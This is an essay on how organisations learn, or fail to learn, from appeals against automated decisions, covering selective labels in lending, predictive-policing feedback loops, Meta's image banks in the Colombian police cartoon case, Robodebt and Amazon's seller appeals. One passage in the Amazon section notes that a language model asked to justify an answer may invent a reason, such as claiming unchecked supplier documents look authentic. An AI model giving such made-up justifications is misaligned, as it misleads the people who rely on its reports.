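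These results assume that the bank sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops that assumption and shows that retraining only on accepted applicants can end as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows. The proof uses an example in which everybody would repay. One applicant in ten has a certain characteristic, and the model starts with a slight preference for that characteristic, so it accepts only those applicants. They all repay, and retraining pushes the preference to its maximum. If the bank saw everyone's outcomes, retraining would remove the preference. The population in this example doesn't react to the model, so the missing outcomes alone cause the failure.

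To fix this, Valdrighi and colleagues train the model on the real outcomes of accepted applicants and, for refused applicants, on a pessimistic estimate based on upper and lower limits for their chance of repaying. The resulting model differs from the right one by no more than a calculable amount, which shrinks as the lender refuses fewer people or narrows the limits. In a simulated lending market, the method came close to retraining with complete information. A real lender would have to find believable limits, and could not get them from the appeals of a group that rarely appeals.

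*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), the best-known account of a runaway feedback loop, models a single officer who patrols one of two areas each day. An urn holds red balls for one area and black balls for the other. Each morning the colour of a ball drawn from the urn decides where she goes, and if she finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. In the basic model, the only data are crime counts from her own patrols, and she finds crime at its true rate wherever she goes.

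The system goes wrong even under these generous assumptions. If crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run share of patrols depends on chance and on how many balls the urn held at the start, and the system never learns that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, nearly all patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the effect but does not remove it.

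The imbalance in the lender's data may not keep growing, because correcting errors in group A reduces A's future reversals. But the process would be close to the urn if the lender sent its appeal advisers to whichever group had more reversals last quarter. The advisers would help more people in group A to appeal, A's reversals would rise again, and group B would get even less attention.

Ensign and colleagues propose a version of inverse weighting as a repair. If the officer spends 90% of her days in one area, the system should discard 90% of the crimes she finds there and 10% of those she finds in the other. In simulations with data from Oakland, California, this brought patrols close to the intended split of 57% to 43%, while the urn without the repair sent every patrol to one area. Ensign and colleagues warn that the repair may fail if recorded crime does not follow true crime. The police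 know how often they visit each area, but the lender can only guess how likely a wrongly refused person is to appeal.

### Audits, exploratory loans and a separate test set

The lender can stop guessing if it chooses some cases at random. The cheapest way is to audit a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. In the first version of the example, 4,600 refusals in group A and 4,950 in group B went unappealed, and 600 and 950 of them were wrongful. If auditors examined 400 from each group and made no mistakes, they would find about 52 wrongful refusals in A and 77 in B. The lender would learn that its unappealed refusals are more often wrongful in B, the reverse of what the appeals suggested. It could also estimate c for each group, which would give it the missing weights.

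The audit would require 800 reviews, compared with 450 for the appeals. For group B, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Real auditors also make mistakes, and they work without the applicant, who may be the only person with the document that proves the refusal wrong. Auditors who only reread the file would miss an error like the paid-off car loan, so they would need to contact at least some of the applicants.

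A lender can answer the question more directly with exploratory approvals, granting loans to a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse and seeing who repays. If it picked 100 of its 10,000 refused applicants at random, about 80 would default, which would be expensive for the lender and bad for the borrowers. Most proposals therefore limit these loans to applicants near the threshold. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) limits the cost by setting a minimum score and a maximum frequency for such loans. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) compares three ways of choosing applicants from the uncertain middle range: at random, by their estimated chance of repaying, or only where the model's margin of error includes the threshold. Its models suggest that even simple exploration can improve fairness without a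 loss of utility. People far below the threshold remain untested, so this kind of exploration won't correct a model that is badly wrong about them.

*JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, gives a rare figure for the cost of exploration. Randomising 8% of decisions lowered the system's score by about half a per cent, or roughly $1.40 to $1.70 per decision. The simulation did not measure the full effect on cash collected, and a badly chosen collection step probably costs less than a loan to someone who cannot repay it.

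Random approvals also make a good test set, provided developers never train on them. Past appeals would make a poor one, because a new model that corrected every wrongful refusal in group A and none in group B would get 320 of the 360 original reversals right, or 89%, while fixing only half of the lender's real errors. Testing on approved borrowers is no better. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which such tests misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models for applicants as a whole. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a gap between groups is a flawed training target when it is measured only among accepted people.

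In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) checked the usual methods of correcting sampling bias against the outcomes of loans that a real lender, Monedo, had approved at random. Most researchers lack such data. Reweighting the training data barely helped, reducing the share of defaults among approved loans from 23.9% to 23.5%. The team's own technique, which infers outcomes for selected rejected applicants, reduced it to 22.1%.

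In a simulation, testing a model on previously accepted clients predicted a default rate of 1.4%, when the real rate was 21%. Kozodoi and colleagues developed a method that estimates performance on accepted and rejected applicants together. On the Monedo data, it cut the typical error in estimating one standard accuracy measure from 0.123 to 0.011. They calculated that a lender using it to decide how many applicants to accept could raise profits by about 8%. The method still needs a reasonable estimate of how many rejected applicants would have repaid, which a lender can get by approving a few applicants at random but not from the appeals it happens to receive.

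## Meta's image bank and the Colombian police cartoon

Unlike the invented lender, which heard too little from some of the people it wronged, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, received many appeals in early 2022. Users won 210 appeals over copies of the same picture, yet the picture stayed on the list that was causing the removals. Meta only needed to delete that one entry.

### How a media-matching bank works

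Meta keeps lists of known pictures and videos, which it calls Media Matching Service banks. When a human reviewer decides that a picture breaks a rule, they send it to a bank. Software converts the picture into a hash, a string of data used to identify it, and compares that hash with the hashes of other pictures on the platform. If the bank is set to delete, the software removes matching posts without anyone looking at them.

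The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American advocacy group, described the technology Meta likely uses in a public comment on the cartoon case. Perceptual hashing gives nearly identical pictures matching hashes, so a copy with a watermark or a slight rotation still matches, though a copy with text written across it may not. The method cannot recognise a forbidden picture that nobody has added to the bank, and it takes no account of why someone posted a picture. The reason for posting hardly matters for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to share in almost any context, but it matters a great deal for a photograph of people killed in a terrorist attack, which the attackers' supporters may post in triumph and a journalist may post as evidence.

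Each bank serves one of Meta's content policies, or part of one. Meta can use a bank to delete posts, add warning screens, advise human reviewers, or mark a picture as harmless so the system leaves it alone. Some banks check only new uploads. Others also search existing posts, so a reviewer's mistake today can remove a post from years ago.

When a moderator mistakenly adds a picture to the image bank, Meta's software removes every copy, including those uploaded later, whereas an ordinary moderation mistake removes only one post. The matching software can also fail. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites Meta's enforcement report for the first quarter of 2022, in which the company said it had restored more than 413,000 items after a bug in its matching technology.

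### Two hundred and ten successful appeals

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions on individual posts. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on those posts, but it only has to reply to the Board's wider recommendations. The Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a cartoon that a Facebook user in Colombia posted as a comment in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. The cartoon imitated the national police crest and showed three officers with raised batons beating a person on the ground, over a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

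At some point a reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the cartoon in a comment, the system found and removed the comment. Three people had seen it and nobody had reported it. The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason from its policy on dangerous organisations to its policy on violence and incitement. After the Board chose the case, Meta looked again, decided the cartoon broke neither policy, and restored the comment about a month after its removal.

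Other users appealed 215 removals of the same cartoon, and reviewers reversed 210 of them, or 98%. Each reversal restored the post, but the entry that had caused the removal stayed in the bank. This was purely reactive correction. Anyone who posted the cartoon the next day could still have it removed, and users who hadn't appealed didn't get their posts back.

The user whose case reached the Board was presumably one of the five who lost their appeals, since the 210 who won had no removal left to contest. The fault behind the removals therefore came to light only through a failed appeal. Meta then reversed all the remaining removals, along with the penalties some accounts had received for them.

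Meta told the Board that it ran two automatic alerts, one for banked content that goes viral and one for banked content with many successful appeals, and that both were active for this bank. The removals and reversals of the cartoon set off an alert, which went to an engineering team around the time Meta removed the user's post. A month later, nobody had reviewed the cartoon and taken it out of the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for re-reviewing it, and Meta did not say when it would have acted.

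As a safeguard, Meta said, two reviewers had to agree before a picture went into any bank under the dangerous-organisations policy. Either two people made the same mistake about the cartoon, or the check failed or was not yet in use when the cartoon was added.

Meta took a long time to verify how many posts it had wrongly removed, then barred the Board from publishing the total, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching systems. The Board called the number significant. Without the total, outsiders cannot calculate the appeal rate, since the 215 appeals could have come from 300 removals or 300,000.

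### What the Board asked for and what Meta offered

The Board made three recommendations and said what evidence would show that Meta had carried out each one. Meta replied on its page about the case, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

| Recommendation | The Board's test | Meta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess banked content that draws many appeals and many successful ones | Meta tells the Board which rates trigger a review and confirms publicly that the process covers every bank that targets violating content | Partly accepted, with gradual adoption bank by bank |
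| Limit the time between flagging a banked item for re-review and removing it | Meta sets a target time, discloses it to the Board and supplies a year of data on progress | Partly accepted, with limits that would probably differ between banks |
| Publish error rates for wrongly banked content, by content policy | The figures appear in Meta's regular enforcement report | Declined |

Meta said it was moving gradually because no single team runs all the banks. Some teams already reassessed content after appeals, while others were still setting up their auditing. In the same reply, Meta described several tools, some in use and some still in development.

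**Spike alerts** cover most banks and flag unusual jumps in appeals. When many people appeal removals of one cluster (a picture and its near-copies), an alert goes to an operations team, which reviews the cluster and removes it from the bank if it is harmless. Meta said spike detection can also limit wrongful removals automatically. For some established banks, teams pick out items with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible re-review.

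**Ignore banks** hold pictures that reviewers have cleared. Deleting the cartoon from the criminal-organisations bank would stop the removals, but another reviewer could add it again later. Moving it to an ignore bank is meant to prevent that.

**The appeals circuit breaker** pauses a cluster once it has a small number of successful appeals and a reasonable ratio of successful to unsuccessful ones. People then review the cluster again. Meta did not publish the number or ratio that triggers a pause. It expected more of its teams to adopt the feature.

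**The hygiene sweep**, which was in early testing, uses appeals to look for common causes behind wrongful removals. It might show that reviewers in one office often mistake satirical crests for gang emblems. A related tool would separate technical faults, such as software treating two different pictures as the same, from human ones, such as a reviewer adding the wrong picture to the bank. The distinction matters because deleting an entry from the bank will not fix faulty matching, and better matching would only have found more copies of the cartoon.

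The first two tools change stored entries, and the third suspends them. Only the sweep looks for lessons that would apply to pictures nobody has appealed yet.

### A circuit breaker with numbers in it

Suppose the rule is to pause a cluster after five reversals, provided that at least half of the decided appeals have succeeded. Only five of the cartoon's 215 appeals failed. If the first five appeals had all succeeded, the rule would have paused the cluster at the fifth decision. At the latest, if all five failures had come first, it would have paused the cluster at the tenth decision, with five successes and five failures. That is less than a twentieth of the way through the appeals.

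How many removals a pause would have prevented depends on when they happened. If the system removed most of the copies in one overnight search of old posts, they were gone before anybody could appeal, and a pause would have protected only later posts. The breaker would still have been useful if Meta had also treated it as a reason to restore the posts already removed, as it eventually did for the cartoon. If the rule only paused future enforcement, people whose posts had already been removed would still have to appeal to get them back.

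Without the ratio condition, any correctly banked picture that drew enough appeals would eventually collect five mistaken reversals. The ratio makes the result depend on how often reviewers err. If they wrongly reverse 10% of appeals over a picture that does break the rules, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least five reversals in the first ten appeals is about 1 in 600. If they wrongly reverse 30%, the chance is about 15%, so a bank with reviewers that unreliable needs a stricter rule.

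A coordinated group could also trip the breaker on purpose. For example, Meta might correctly bank a recruitment picture for an armed group. Five supporters then post it with captions written like news reports, and the system removes all five posts. They appeal, and reviewers who read the captions restore the posts as journalism. The cluster now has five reversals and a 100% success rate on appeal, so the breaker pauses it, and hundreds of other accounts post the same picture as propaganda. This could happen without any mistake by the reviewers, since each disguised post may have been acceptable with its caption.

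The opposite attack is harder. People who wanted the police cartoon to stay banned could lower the ratio by posting it with threatening captions, appealing and losing. But the rule takes effect as soon as wins equal losses, so they would have to lose appeals faster than honest users won them, which for the cartoon meant more than 200 losing appeals.

An operator could make the first attack harder by requiring reversals from accounts with no visible connection to each other, or by ignoring accounts created in the past week. Both precautions would also slow honest protest, which often comes from connected people and new accounts. Keeping the threshold secret helps a little, but a patient group can find it by trial and error.

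### Why a pause is safer than a deletion

An automatic rule could delete the entry instead of pausing it. Either would have immediately stopped the removals of the cartoon. The two options differ when the rule is triggered by an image that does break Meta's policies.

Suppose users post 1,000 copies of the recruitment picture a day. If the breaker pauses the cluster and a person reviews it within 36 hours, about 1,500 copies get through before the system starts removing them again. If the rule deletes the entry, 1,000 copies get through every day until somebody notices and adds the picture to the bank again. Moving it automatically to an ignore bank would be worse, because the group would then have gained protection for its propaganda. Unlike the count of reversals, a review can also show whether the entry was a mistake, the successful appeals were a trick, or the picture is acceptable in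 some posts but not others.

For a picture of the last kind, the operator should keep the entry in the bank but change what happens when an upload matches it. The Center for Democracy & Technology proposes automatically removing only content that breaks the rules in every context, and sending other matches to a moderator, who would decide about each one. Five reversals on a news photograph may mean that the operator chose the wrong action for the bank, rather than the wrong picture.

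A pause also works better than an alert when nobody responds. Nobody answered the alert about the cartoon for a month, and the wrongful entry stayed active all that time. If a breaker had paused the cluster instead, the same delay would have left a harmless cartoon online. With the recruitment picture, however, a delay would leave propaganda online, so a pause needs a deadline and a named team. Context doesn't excuse images of child abuse, and every copy does harm, so for those it makes more sense to keep removing matches while someone urgently reviews the entry.

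None of this helps if too few people appeal. Suppose the system removes 100 copies of a harmless picture that circulates in a small language community, and 2% of the users appeal. Even if both appeals succeed, they won't trigger a rule that requires five reversals. The Center for Democracy & Technology suggests telling users when a removal was due to a match, and letting them appeal the picture's place in the bank as well as the removal of their own post. Both changes might raise the number of appeals, and one successful appeal against the entry could have the same effect as five reversals. The group also wants moderators to be able to challenge an entry, which would have given each of the reviewers who restored the cartoon a way to report the cause.

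### The error rates Meta would not publish

Meta gave two main reasons for declining the third recommendation. It said that figures for individual banks could confuse readers who lacked the context. It also said that an error rate for banks alone would give an incomplete picture of accuracy, because matching is one part of a larger system in which the second or third step may correct an error made at the first.

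The second reason is partly persuasive, because a bank that only sends matches to human reviewers could contain many bad entries and cause few wrongful removals. But in the cartoon's case, the later steps did not correct the mistake for everyone. One of those steps, the appeal, failed for the user whose case the Board took and did not help people who never appealed. The first reason also applies to a slightly different request, because the Board had asked for figures by content policy, and Meta itself says that one policy may have several banks.

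In 2022 Meta told the Board that it usually audited banks one at a time, that their different purposes made overall accuracy hard to measure, and that it was working on a unified metric. The Board replied that without figures for each policy, Meta could not tell where the technology worked well and where it did not. Published error rates would have let outsiders judge the banks directly, while reversals provide only a partial check on a platform's claims of accuracy.

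### From 2023 to 2026

Meta's later public reports describe more tools and tighter deadlines but give little evidence of their effect. In February, Meta (2023) reported that some teams had begun small-scale tests of ways to remove wrongly banked content. In May, Meta (2023) described how staff in some policy areas went through successful appeals by hand to find clusters that should never have been in a bank. The problem with the cartoon had been the delay between a successful appeal and the removal of the cluster behind it, and Meta hoped to shorten that delay by automating the manual search within the year.

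By then some areas required at least three reviewers to agree before content entered a bank, and teams held periodic "clean-up sprints" to remove poor entries. For certain groups of violations, Meta had also switched on alerts that called in reviewers when the system acted on a type of content more often than a set level. These alerts could catch a mistakenly banked picture that was widely posted even if nobody appealed, but a rarely posted one would stay in the bank until a clean-up.

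In November Meta (2023) marked the first recommendation as complete but still classed it as partly implemented. A working group had taken on standardising how the banks operate, including reassessing content with high rates of successful appeal "where applicable". That wording does not meet the Board's test, which required Meta to confirm publicly that reassessment was active for all banks targeting violating content. Meta did not state the triggering rates in the update either, although it could have given those to the Board privately.

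The clearest advance came in the report on the second half of 2024, in which Meta described a new system that flags a banked item when it matches a large volume of harmless content. The system pauses action on the item until someone reviews it, which Meta expects within 36 hours, and reviewers remove it from the bank if it breaks no rule. This would have dealt with both failures in the cartoon case if it had worked as described. Meta said it was still working on guidance for restoring posts that the system had already removed by mistake. It also planned to give the Board a confidential overview of its enforcement accuracy.

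The updates from February, May and November 2023 and from late 2024 contain no figures for how many items the alerts caught, how many of those were harmless, or how often reviewers met their deadline. They also contain no statement that every bank has the tools. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), published in March 2026, covers Meta's progress on 326 of the Board's recommendations. In the appendix, Meta lists the recommendations case by case and marks the time limit for removing wrongly banked content as complete and implemented in part.

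## Robodebt and the tribunal rulings that changed nothing

An Australian government department lost hundreds of appeals over the same fault in a debt-collection system but left the fault in place for years. The system, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2020 and was meant to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. Terry Carney, a law professor who decided some of the appeals, says in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that it raised 794,000 false and unlawful debts against about 526,000 people.

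### How an average became a debt

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what she earned in each fortnight. The tax office knew only what each employer had paid her over a longer period, often the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, used software to spread this income evenly over the fortnights and compare the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department invited her to prove that she had not under-reported. If she failed to, it demanded back the part of her benefit that she would not have received on the higher income.

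Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and claims a benefit of $400 a fortnight from January to June. She truthfully reports no earnings in those months. Assume for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 in the Australian financial year, which runs from July to June.

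The software divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight. Someone earning that much would lose 50 cents of benefit per dollar on $800 of that income, which comes to $400, the whole payment. The software treats all 13 payments as mistakes and calculates a debt of 13 × $400 = $5,200. A 10% penalty brings it to $5,720. She owes nothing, and the debt appears only because averaging moved half of her wages into months when she had none.

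If the employer had given her exact dates of work, the software would have averaged over only those dates and got her case right. But employers could report the whole financial year instead. The department also knew that averages were unreliable. Its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

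Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details when necessary. Robodebt left that work to the recipients. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described the consequences in an overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. The department did not warn people who went online and confirmed a correct annual income that it would use their answer to calculate a debt. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact.

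Robodebt was a fixed rule and involved no machine learning, so the department had no model to retrain. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of "a system of business rules" that could take only specific, defined actions. Officials could have learned from the appeals that the department needed to stop treating an average as proof and go back to asking employers for fortnightly records.

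### What the tribunal decided, and how often

People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. On 8 March 2017 Carney, then a member of the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain. The Canberra Times reports that he ruled against the scheme four more times that year. In September he learned that the government would not renew his appointment. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that the government did this to prevent scrutiny.

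Other members also rejected averaging, but published counts of their rulings differ. According to Royal Commission figures cited in the Canberra Times, the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate in 431 cases going back to 2016, because the department had calculated it by averaging. The tribunal accepted averaging in 114 others. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, told Parliament that the tribunal had found it wrong to use averaging for all or part of a debt in 424 of more than 500 cases. His speech was published as the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

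The figures of 431 and 424 appear to be counts of the same thing. The Royal Commission issued a corrected report four days after the first, which may explain the small difference, but neither Shorten nor the newspaper gives a reason for it.

Carney's figure of 220 is harder to match to the larger counts. He describes these as findings that the scheme was illegal, which is probably a narrower category. A tribunal member can decide that an average is too weak to prove one person's debt without ruling on whether the method is lawful. Carney also says the tribunal dealt with 0.05% of the unlawful debts, which supports this reading, because 0.05% of 794,000 is about 400, close to the larger counts.

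According to the Royal Commission, the tribunal rejected averaging in 431 of 545 cases (79%). Holmes also found that in the 114 cases decided in the department's favour, the tribunal had not considered the laws and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful.

Too few debts reached the tribunal to show how large the average error was or who suffered most, and estimating either from those cases would have raised the same problem of selection bias that the invented lender faced. The department could still have learned that its method was unlawful without a representative sample, because Carney's reasoning applied to every debt that rested on averaging alone, whether or not the person had appealed.

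### Why losing quietly was safer than appealing

The department applied each ruling only to the person who had won and went on averaging everyone else's income. It repeated this reactive correction hundreds of times. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier if it thought Carney was wrong, or accepted his ruling and stopped averaging.

The tribunal heard first-tier cases in private and did not publish the decisions, but an appeal to the second tier would have made a case public. By accepting each defeat, the department kept the rulings from other recipients, their lawyers and the press. One of its lawyers, advising on a ruling of May 2018, warned that an appeal would make the question of legality public and undermine the "whole approach" of the scheme's first automated phase. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, dropped an appeal in that case.

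The government said it had not appealed the rulings because it wanted to spare vulnerable people a second hearing. The Royal Commission considered it reasonable to be cynical about this explanation. It said that even if the concern was genuine, the department had to weigh it against the wider question of whether a government programme was legal.

The department also failed to tell tribunal members about the earlier rulings when they heard new cases. It then rejected Carney's reasoning on the grounds that not all members had adopted it. Some of those members may never have seen it, so the department was partly responsible for the disagreement.

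The government used much the same approach in court, where correcting individual decisions helped protect the system that had produced them. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt, and five days later the department recalculated it. Carney says the government wiped out the debt that May, shortly before the hearing, which left the court with nothing to decide. The government tried this again with Deanna Amato, but would not pay interest on the money it had already taken from her, so her case went ahead and succeeded in November 2019.

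### Thirteen thousand decisions a year

Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, told the Royal Commission that she had never read Carney's March 2017 ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* reports that she said the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and her branch of 400 people could not read them all.

That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The staff had other duties, and no manager could have read all 13,000 alone. But a departmental lawyer had already read the March ruling to advise on an appeal, and found no legal error in it and no grounds for appealing. A more senior colleague agreed.

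The department could have asked its lawyers to add one entry to each such advice: the ground on which it had lost, chosen from a short list. For example:

- **The recipient produced payslips that the department had not seen.** The department corrects her debt, and the software may need no change.
- **The software counted one employer twice.** This was a known fault, and the repair is better matching of employers' names.
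- **An average does not prove what someone earned in a fortnight.** The department has to stop averaging or appeal.

Counting defeats by ground each month would have separated the third kind from ordinary disputes about evidence. Carney's five rulings alone would have formed a cluster by the end of 2017, and the other members' rulings would have added to it. A sensible rule would send any reasoned decision that the whole method is unlawful to senior lawyers the first time one appears.

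In April 2017 Bundy sent the department's chief counsel, its most senior lawyer, a summary of tribunal cases about the automated scheme. She sent an update on 18 May, ten weeks after Carney's March ruling against the department. It included that ruling and noted that there were no grounds for appeal.

The government did not announce an end to debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, two and a half years later. The scheme carried out about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and 929,000 from early 2017 onwards, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), so stopping in May 2017 would probably have prevented most of the reviews. Not every review produced a debt, but many people suffered severely from those that did. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

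### Failing to notice and choosing not to act

The Royal Commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions together, drawing out their legal principles or sending important ones to senior staff. Renée Leon, who became head of the Department of Human Services in September 2017, learned in February 2018 of a ruling by Carney. She asked the chief counsel, "Did we make an error?" The chief counsel told her the department had not. Leon relied on that answer, and the Royal Commission thought this was reasonable at that stage. A monthly count of lost cases might have given her grounds to doubt the chief counsel's answer.

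Other officials already knew about the legal problem. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, told the same department in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department paid for the draft but did not act on it or ask for a final version. These officials would have learned little from more reports of tribunal defeats.

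Some officials also hid the problem from people who might have stopped the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent investigator of complaints about government, in 2017. The Ombudsman then reported that the scheme complied with the law, and both departments cited his report to defend the scheme.

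The commission classed both officials' conduct as corrupt, though it did not have enough admissible evidence to recommend prosecution. It cleared four other people, including the chief counsel and Leon's predecessor. Its findings therefore do not prove that everyone who left the rulings unanswered was dishonest. Some may have trusted colleagues, avoided an unwelcome question or assumed that someone else had settled it.

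Better monitoring would have helped Leon more than it would have persuaded officials who wanted the scheme to continue. Stopping those officials required someone outside the two departments who could see the rulings and act on them.

### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes five recommendations about the tribunal. Two would help senior officials notice significant decisions. Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services, should identify first-tier cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officers there and at the Department of Social Services. The Department of Social Services should also have its own system for bringing significant decisions to its secretary. The *Report* also recommends better training for the lawyers who advise on appeals, including on the duty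 to pay due regard to the tribunal's decisions.

The remaining two would make it harder to ignore a ruling on purpose. The tribunal's successor should publish first-tier social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or affect policy. The government should also bring back the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that oversaw the system for reviewing government decisions until it was abolished in 2015.

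These systems depend on who decides which rulings are significant. If the chief counsel who told Leon there was no error had also chosen which cases to send her, she might have seen none of them. A simple count of rulings by ground, published or sent to an outside body, leaves less to one person's judgement. None of the five recommendations would require a department that keeps losing on the same point to either appeal or change its practice, a choice the Department of Human Services avoided.

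In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle. Carney believed this would guarantee against another Robodebt, but Holmes wrote in her preface that success would depend on the will of the government of the day. Her view fits the evidence better, because the officials who buried legal advice already had duties and did not carry them out.

By the time Holmes reported, Services Australia had already started regular meetings and a quarterly newsletter about tribunal and court decisions, and the secretary of the Department of Social Services was getting monthly litigation reports. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024.

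Reform of automated decision-making has been slower. Holmes had recommended a consistent legal framework, with clear routes to review and public access to the rules that software applies, and a body to monitor and audit automated systems. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as ongoing that November. In March 2026 the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law to govern how the public service uses automated decisions (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

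## Amazon's seller appeals and learning why a decision was reversed

The Australian department made little use of the written reasons it had for hundreds of its tribunal defeats. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that does use the reasons behind reversals. When Amazon acts against a seller, for example over a faulty product, the seller can appeal. A first reviewer screens the appeal. If she rejects it, a second reviewer examines it and may reverse the rejection. The system stores past disagreements between the two reviewers and uses them to recommend decisions on new appeals.

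### Reversals that the file cannot explain

According to Du and colleagues, second reviewers often reverse a rejection because they made an extra check, such as confirming an invoice, not because they judged the same evidence better. A model that is trained only on the file and the outcome cannot learn that the extra check led to the reversal.

Suppose that 100 rejected sellers each submit an invoice that looks genuine. The second reviewer phones the suppliers, who confirm 60 invoices and deny issuing the other 40, so she reinstates 60 sellers. Nothing in the files distinguishes the two groups. A model trained on the files and the outcomes can do no better than approve all 100, which reinstates 40 sellers with forged invoices. More files of this kind would not improve it. The model can't learn the useful lesson, which is to phone the supplier, because the training data doesn't record the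 calls. A language model that has to justify its answer may also invent a reason, for example that the supplier's documents appear authentic, when nobody has checked them.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) uses the term asymmetric imitation learning for copying experts who may know things the learner does not. An experiment in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) suggests how much such knowledge can matter. One language model criticised the actions of three smaller ones, which then trained on the criticism. Taking away the critic's inside information, such as the reference answers, lowered the smaller models' success by 7.5% on average. Cutting the critic's detailed instructions while keeping that information did much less harm.

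An operator can't tell from outcomes alone which reversals depended on information the system lacked. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) studies college advisers who work with an algorithm. It proves that data on decisions and outcomes cannot in general show whether the advisers acted on information the algorithm didn't have, so the study also uses the advisers' notes about their dealings with students.

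Knowing why a decision was reversed helps an operator choose the repair. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, sort the reasons clinicians override software that recommends treatments. If a patient has told her doctor that she stopped taking her tablets, the software needs that information as an input. If the doctor disagrees on the same facts, developers can change how the software ranks treatments. If the doctor ran out of time, they should disregard the override. In one example, 35 of 50 doctors decline to start a recommended heart drug because they are unsure how to manage it. These doctors need support in prescribing the drug, but a model trained on their refusals would stop recommending it to patients who need it. Singh and colleagues have not yet published a test of their scheme. They would also have to infer each reason from patterns of behaviour because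 clinicians don't label their overrides, whereas Amazon's reviewers write down what they checked.

### An appeal over expired food

In January 2025 a customer complained to Amazon about food that had arrived three months past its date. Amazon had handled the delivery for the seller, so it was unclear which of them was at fault. The first decision went against the seller under a zero-tolerance policy on food safety. Over the next 107 days, the seller sent more evidence, reviewers made more checks, and Amazon approved the appeal.

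Du and colleagues divide each review into four layers. Evidence is what the file contains, and actions are the checks that a reviewer made. Factors are what the results of those checks mean for the decision, which is the last layer. The expired-food appeal looks roughly like this:

| Layer | First review | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A complaint about expired food; delivery by Amazon | Purchase orders, inventory records, stock-rotation documents, an outside warehouse inspection |
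| Actions | Confirming the complaint | Reviewing the inventory, checking storage conditions, verifying the supplier |
| Factors | Expired food reached a customer | Stock rotation was sound; the incident was isolated |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

To store an appeal, a language model works backwards through the reviewers' notes. It starts with each decision, then finds the factors that the reviewer cited, the checks behind each factor and the evidence behind each check. It is allowed to record only checks that a reviewer documented. It also merges different descriptions of the same check, so "manual registry check" and "portal lookup" are both recorded as verifying the supplier. Ordinary software then confirms that every factor has a supporting check and every check has supporting evidence, and has the model redo any part that fails. The system also links the first reviewer's factor to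 the one that overrode it. Here, "expired food reached a customer" would be linked to "the incident was isolated", which was based on one defect against 4,523 compliant transactions.

Suppose another seller appeals over a jar of expired spices. The system retrieves the 20 most similar stored appeals, and the language model narrows them to five. It looks in those five for the same reason for rejection, follows the links to the factors that overrode it, and lists the checks that supported those factors. It then searches the new seller's file for evidence to satisfy each check.

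The seller's file contains inventory records but nothing from her supplier. If the supplier check is critical, the system makes no decision and requests the missing evidence, such as the original purchase invoice. If the check would only have strengthened her case, the system can still approve the appeal.

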